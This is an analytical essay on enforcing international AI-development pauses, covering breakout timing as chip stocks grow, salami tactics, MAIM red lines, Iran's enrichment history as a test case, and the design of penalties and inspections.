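Even if algorithms did not improve, an agreement would become easier to break as countries acquired more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's position. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that began a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a secret project and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

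In Gan's example, a country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it advances without being caught in time, and 1 if both race, as they do when cheating is caught in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, ensuring that chance takes more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, they reach this limit almost 19 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months.

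| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

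Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's main example, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after the pause ended, so a country that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat. However, a 32 per cent chance of detection would deter only a rival that weighs the odds as Gan supposes, and a rival that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

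The dates in this result are less dependable than its general finding that a pause becomes harder to protect every month if it limits training but lets the stock of chips grow. MIRI's draft would track new chips and confine large groups of them to monitored buildings, but it would not remove them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could therefore break out quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the milder rule partly to make the agreement politically possible and to let people keep using existing AI. Two governments that could not accept dismantling could instead freeze the total number of chips, which would stop the growth that shortens Gan's response time. If they could not agree on a freeze, they would need to review the agreement while they still had time to act on a violation.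 In Gan's main example, a review after one year would come in time, but waiting two years would be too late.

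## Holding the line against small steps

A rival can get around an agreed line without openly breaking it. It crosses the line by so little that a response would look excessive, waits for the complaints to fade, and then goes a little further. Political scientists call this salami tactics.

### Why small steps go unanswered

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling imagines a child whose parents have forbidden it to go in the water. The child dips its feet from the bank, then stands up in the shallows, then starts to wade, and at each step it can argue that nothing has really changed. Before long the parents are shouting at it to stay within sight. Governments do something similar when they call a trespass accidental if anyone objects and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. This works because most commitments are vague in their details, and no government goes to war the first time a few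 drunken soldiers wander across its border.

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) treats each step as a fait accompli, a change that one state makes without its rival's consent. The rival must then accept the change or take on the burden of undoing it. To decide, the rival weighs the burden of responding against the expected benefit, which is everything it stands to lose, including from later steps, multiplied by the chance that the response works. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threat. But long series of such gains against the same country have been rare.

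According to Maass, salami tactics are most attractive when the aggressor loses little by taking each step, the step is hard to reverse, retaliation would be damaging for the rival, further gains are possible, and the aggressor can calm its rival's fears about what comes next. AI development fits this description well. A new model usually earns money for its developer, and once the developer has stored copies elsewhere, destroying a data centre does not get rid of the model. Bombing the data centre could also start a war. And a government can truthfully say that the model is for writing software or finding new drugs.

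General progress also advances the dangerous abilities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that a model designed to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. A state that wants to stop models from getting better at AI research therefore has to object to their getting better at programming. Companies that release a modest improvement every few months for commercial reasons will take their country past a line just as surely as a government that planned to cross it.

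### The cost of judging each step alone

Suppose State A and State B are both at 35 on the capability scale. As before, A thinks the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 65, and A would lose 40 if either state crossed the threshold. A can block any one-unit step by B, but A loses 5 when it does, perhaps through lost trade or the risk of a wider conflict.

A estimates that B's first unit carries a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe. That is an expected loss of 1.3, so blocking the unit at a loss of 5 is not worthwhile. The expected loss grows as B advances, but it does not reach 5 until B is at 57.

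| B's position | A's expected loss from B's next unit | Chance, as A saw it at 35, that B would cross the threshold by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 45 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 55 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 57 | 5.0 | 73% |

If B plans to stop at 55, A never responds, even though A believed at the start that such an advance would probably ruin them both. Even if A counts the unit of lead it loses with each step, it would find the next step worth blocking only once B reached 55, where B stops anyway.

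A reaches the opposite conclusion if it treats the first unit as the start of an advance to 55. The expected loss from the whole advance is about 27, so accepting a loss of 5 to respond at the outset is worthwhile even if the response has only a one-in-five chance of ending the advance. If the response is sure to work, a 15 per cent chance that B will go all the way to 55 is enough to justify it.

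This assumes that one response ends the whole advance. If B tried again each time, A would lose 100 by blocking all 20 units and would do better to let B advance. So responding to the first step is useful only if it changes what B expects to happen at the next one.

A can try to shape those expectations by fixing its response in advance. B's first unit is worth only about 0.33 by its more optimistic estimate, which is the 1 unit of lead it gains minus an expected loss of 0.67. If B is sure that A will block every step, it has no reason to try, and A never loses the 5 that blocking would take. But if B tests the threat, A must again lose 5 to prevent a loss of 1.3, and B knows this. A has to make backing down more damaging to itself, for example by promising its allies that it will respond, or arrange for the response to begin without a new decision.

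Waiting until B has completed a step further weakens A's case for responding. If crossing the threshold has immediate effects and nothing has happened, the danger from that step is over. A has then lost only a unit of lead, and its main reason to respond is fear of the next step.

### Whether MAIM has a usable red line

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it goes too far, and the main red line its supporters suggest is fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly, so it may never be clear that a rival has crossed the line. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists the same problem among the reasons for doubting MAIM. The United States could gradually add computing power and run larger training runs without giving China an obvious moment to act.

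Hendrycks and Khoja reply that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. They also expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But a rival could automate 99 per cent of its research, and speed it up enormously, without fully automating it. Full automation is therefore usable as a last line, but it does little to keep a rival from approaching that line.

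A foreign government would also struggle to see how much of the research was automated. MAIM's supporters suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to enforce a line that it needs inspections to monitor. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary, but they expect inspections to make those lines enforceable. The circularity objection is strong against a threat based on automated research alone, but much weaker if the first demand is for access to large data centres, because a refusal would be easy to recognise.

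Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out where that threshold lies. But taking down a power grid is a single large act, and an attacker who misjudges the line may suffer terribly. Small steps let a rival test an ambiguous threat at little risk. Suppose B thinks each unit carries a 5 per cent chance of a response that would inflict a loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.5, more than the 0.33 that B gains from its first unit, so B stays put. If A has ignored other breaches and B now puts the chance at 3 per cent, the expected loss is 0.3 and B advances.

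Ambiguity can therefore deter small steps, but only while the rival believes a response is reasonably likely. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws work well with vague words such as "reasonable". But courts decide what those words mean in each case, and the United States and China have no court that both would obey.

Their last argument is that a rival can learn where the line is from early, limited responses. Delaney similarly argues that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But the rival can learn where the line is only if it understands which of its actions provoked the response and who was responding. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. The general risk of sabotage may deter a rival, but the rival can't learn from anonymous sabotage what a particular government will not accept.

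In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, Abecassis found that the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed development, but Abecassis had not yet seen it halt development, and calls this a limited sample. A slowdown can still be valuable, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that having to protect a project against attack would use up resources and might push developers towards less alarming methods. Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months, by multiplying a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the US would back down.

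### Iran's enrichment as a test

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American pre-emptive action to stop Iran's nuclear development, so Iran is a fair test of their argument. It should also be an easier case than AI, because everyone accepts the same measure of enrichment and inspectors had access to Iran's plants for years.

About 7 of every 1,000 uranium atoms in ore are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. To enrich the uranium to 20 per cent uranium-235, a plant removes about 965 of the other atoms and leaves 35 atoms in total. To reach the 90 per cent normally used in weapons, it must then remove only 27 more. (This ignores uranium-235 lost along the way.) FDD (2024), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimates that enriching to 20 per cent takes 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium, and enriching to 60 per cent takes 99 per cent.

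| Enrichment | When Iran reached it | Atoms left of the original 1,000 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit under the 2015 nuclear deal | 191 | Iran kept to the limit until July 2019 |
| 4.5% | July 2019 | 156 | An explosion at a centrifuge factory a year later |
| 20% | January 2021 | 35 | Sabotage at the Natanz enrichment site in April |
| 60% | April 2021 | 12 | No open attack on the enrichment plants until June 2025 |

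The deal had eased sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran kept to its terms for more than another year. Iran then raised its enrichment level, started using advanced centrifuges in September 2019 and began enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant that November, according to The Iran Primer's *Biden & Iran*. A year later its stockpile of low-enriched uranium was about 12 times the limit. The Iran Primer describes the first breaches as "incremental and calibrated" and says the step to 4.5 per cent posed no short-term risk by itself. That judgement was reasonable, but less than two years after that step Iran had done nearly all the enrichment work for a bomb.

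Limited responses did not persuade Iran to stop its nuclear programme. The National (2025) reports that Iran blamed Israel for the explosion at the centrifuge factory in July 2020. After the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated later that year, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to speed up the programme. Davenport, Masterson and Kim report that Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in response to the sabotage of April 2021. The explosion and the sabotage may have delayed the work, and Iran might have taken the same steps anyway to gain relief from American sanctions. But this record counts against the idea that early sabotage reliably shows a rival where to stop.

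Iran did hold one line, at least until the war, by not building a nuclear bomb. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) recounts that Iran halted its secret weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack. It then pursued "hedging", which meant keeping the ability to build a bomb without building one. By October 2023, it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks.

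Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, warns that a state can learn from an explicit red line how close it may safely come. The Obama administration's line was that Iran must not acquire a nuclear weapon, which left the steps before that open to argument. In 2012 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu proposed drawing the line earlier, at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. That was easier to measure, but Lebovic points out that adding centrifuges to make low-enriched uranium was just as dangerous. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs would have a similar gap if developers could keep improving their algorithms.

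Stopping just short of building a bomb did not keep Iran safe. Brewer finds that Iranian leaders at first saw their closeness to a bomb as an advantage. In 2024, as Iran's allied militias and missile forces weakened, they came to see the programme as a vulnerability and quietly moved closer to a weapon. The programme eventually drew the attack they had hoped it would deter. A state that races to the edge in AI could face the same problem, because its rivals expect less warning of the last step as it gets closer to automated research.

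In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back into the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. The agency's last estimate, from the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan that day and still do not know exactly where the plant is.

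Lebovic had predicted that an attack would make Iran less willing to admit inspectors, since their findings could help the next attacker choose targets. The late response destroyed much of the equipment but left the attackers knowing much less about what remained. Sabotaging an AI project could have the same result, and a model is far easier to copy and hide than uranium.

The comparison with Iran is limited because Iran was much weaker than its opponents and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would be far more dangerous for the attacker, so each country would probably tolerate even more small steps by the other than Iran's opponents did.

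### Making small steps count

A government can make salami tactics less rewarding by measuring every advance from a fixed starting point. Suppose A counts from 35 and commits to blocking B's fourth unit. B can then take only three, which by A's estimate cuts the chance of catastrophe from 67 per cent to 10 per cent. But if A restarts the count at every annual review, B can take three units a year and reach 55 in the seventh year without triggering a response. The count also has to include better algorithms, better tools and wider access, or a rival will advance by whichever route nobody is measuring. A should expect B to use its full allowance, so the limit needs a safety buffer.

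Regular reviews help because the discussion is already scheduled, so no official has to argue that one modest release should be treated as a crisis. At each review, officials should ask how they would react if the rival had made all its progress since the agreement overnight, and how far it will have advanced by the next review at the same pace. The limits could tighten at each review unless both governments chose to leave them unchanged, so that delay would no longer favour the state that was advancing.

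To deter small steps, a government also needs penalties with few enough drawbacks for itself that it will actually impose them. Maass recommends preparing a range of responses, including non-military ones, because threats of war over minor gains are hard to believe. In the example, a guaranteed penalty of 0.5 for each unit would outweigh B's gain of 0.33 from the first, and B expects to gain even less from later ones. If A detected only half of B's steps, the penalty would have to be more than 0.67. A would have reason to impose it for the first unit as long as A lost less than 1.3 by doing so.

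A fixed penalty can fail to deter B. If B valued each unit of lead at 2, its first unit would be worth 1.33, more than the 0.5 penalty, so B would accept the penalty and carry on. The penalty should therefore rise with B's total advance.

Schelling describes a successful use of this kind of pressure. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman cut off new supplies to the French army until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies. China depends less on American chips, and Washington already restricts which ones China can buy, so there is less left to withhold. The United States could instead offer China more chips under an agreement and suspend deliveries automatically after a violation.

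Penalties also have to stop when the violation does, because a government that expects penalties whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was still keeping to the 2015 deal. In May 2019, The Iran Primer recounts, the United States also threatened to punish anyone who helped Iran sell its surplus enriched uranium, which made it harder for Iran to stay within the stockpile limit.

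Automatic responses should be small and easy to reverse, because monitors will sometimes be wrong. A government can resume chip deliveries the day after a false alarm, but it can't undo a missile strike, so sabotage and military action should always require a fresh decision by people who have examined the evidence. Schelling suggests that where a precise trigger is impossible, an occasional unpredictable response can serve a similar purpose. Random attacks between nuclear powers would be reckless, but inspectors could choose data centres at random and arrive without warning. A rival planning many small violations would then risk being caught at each one.
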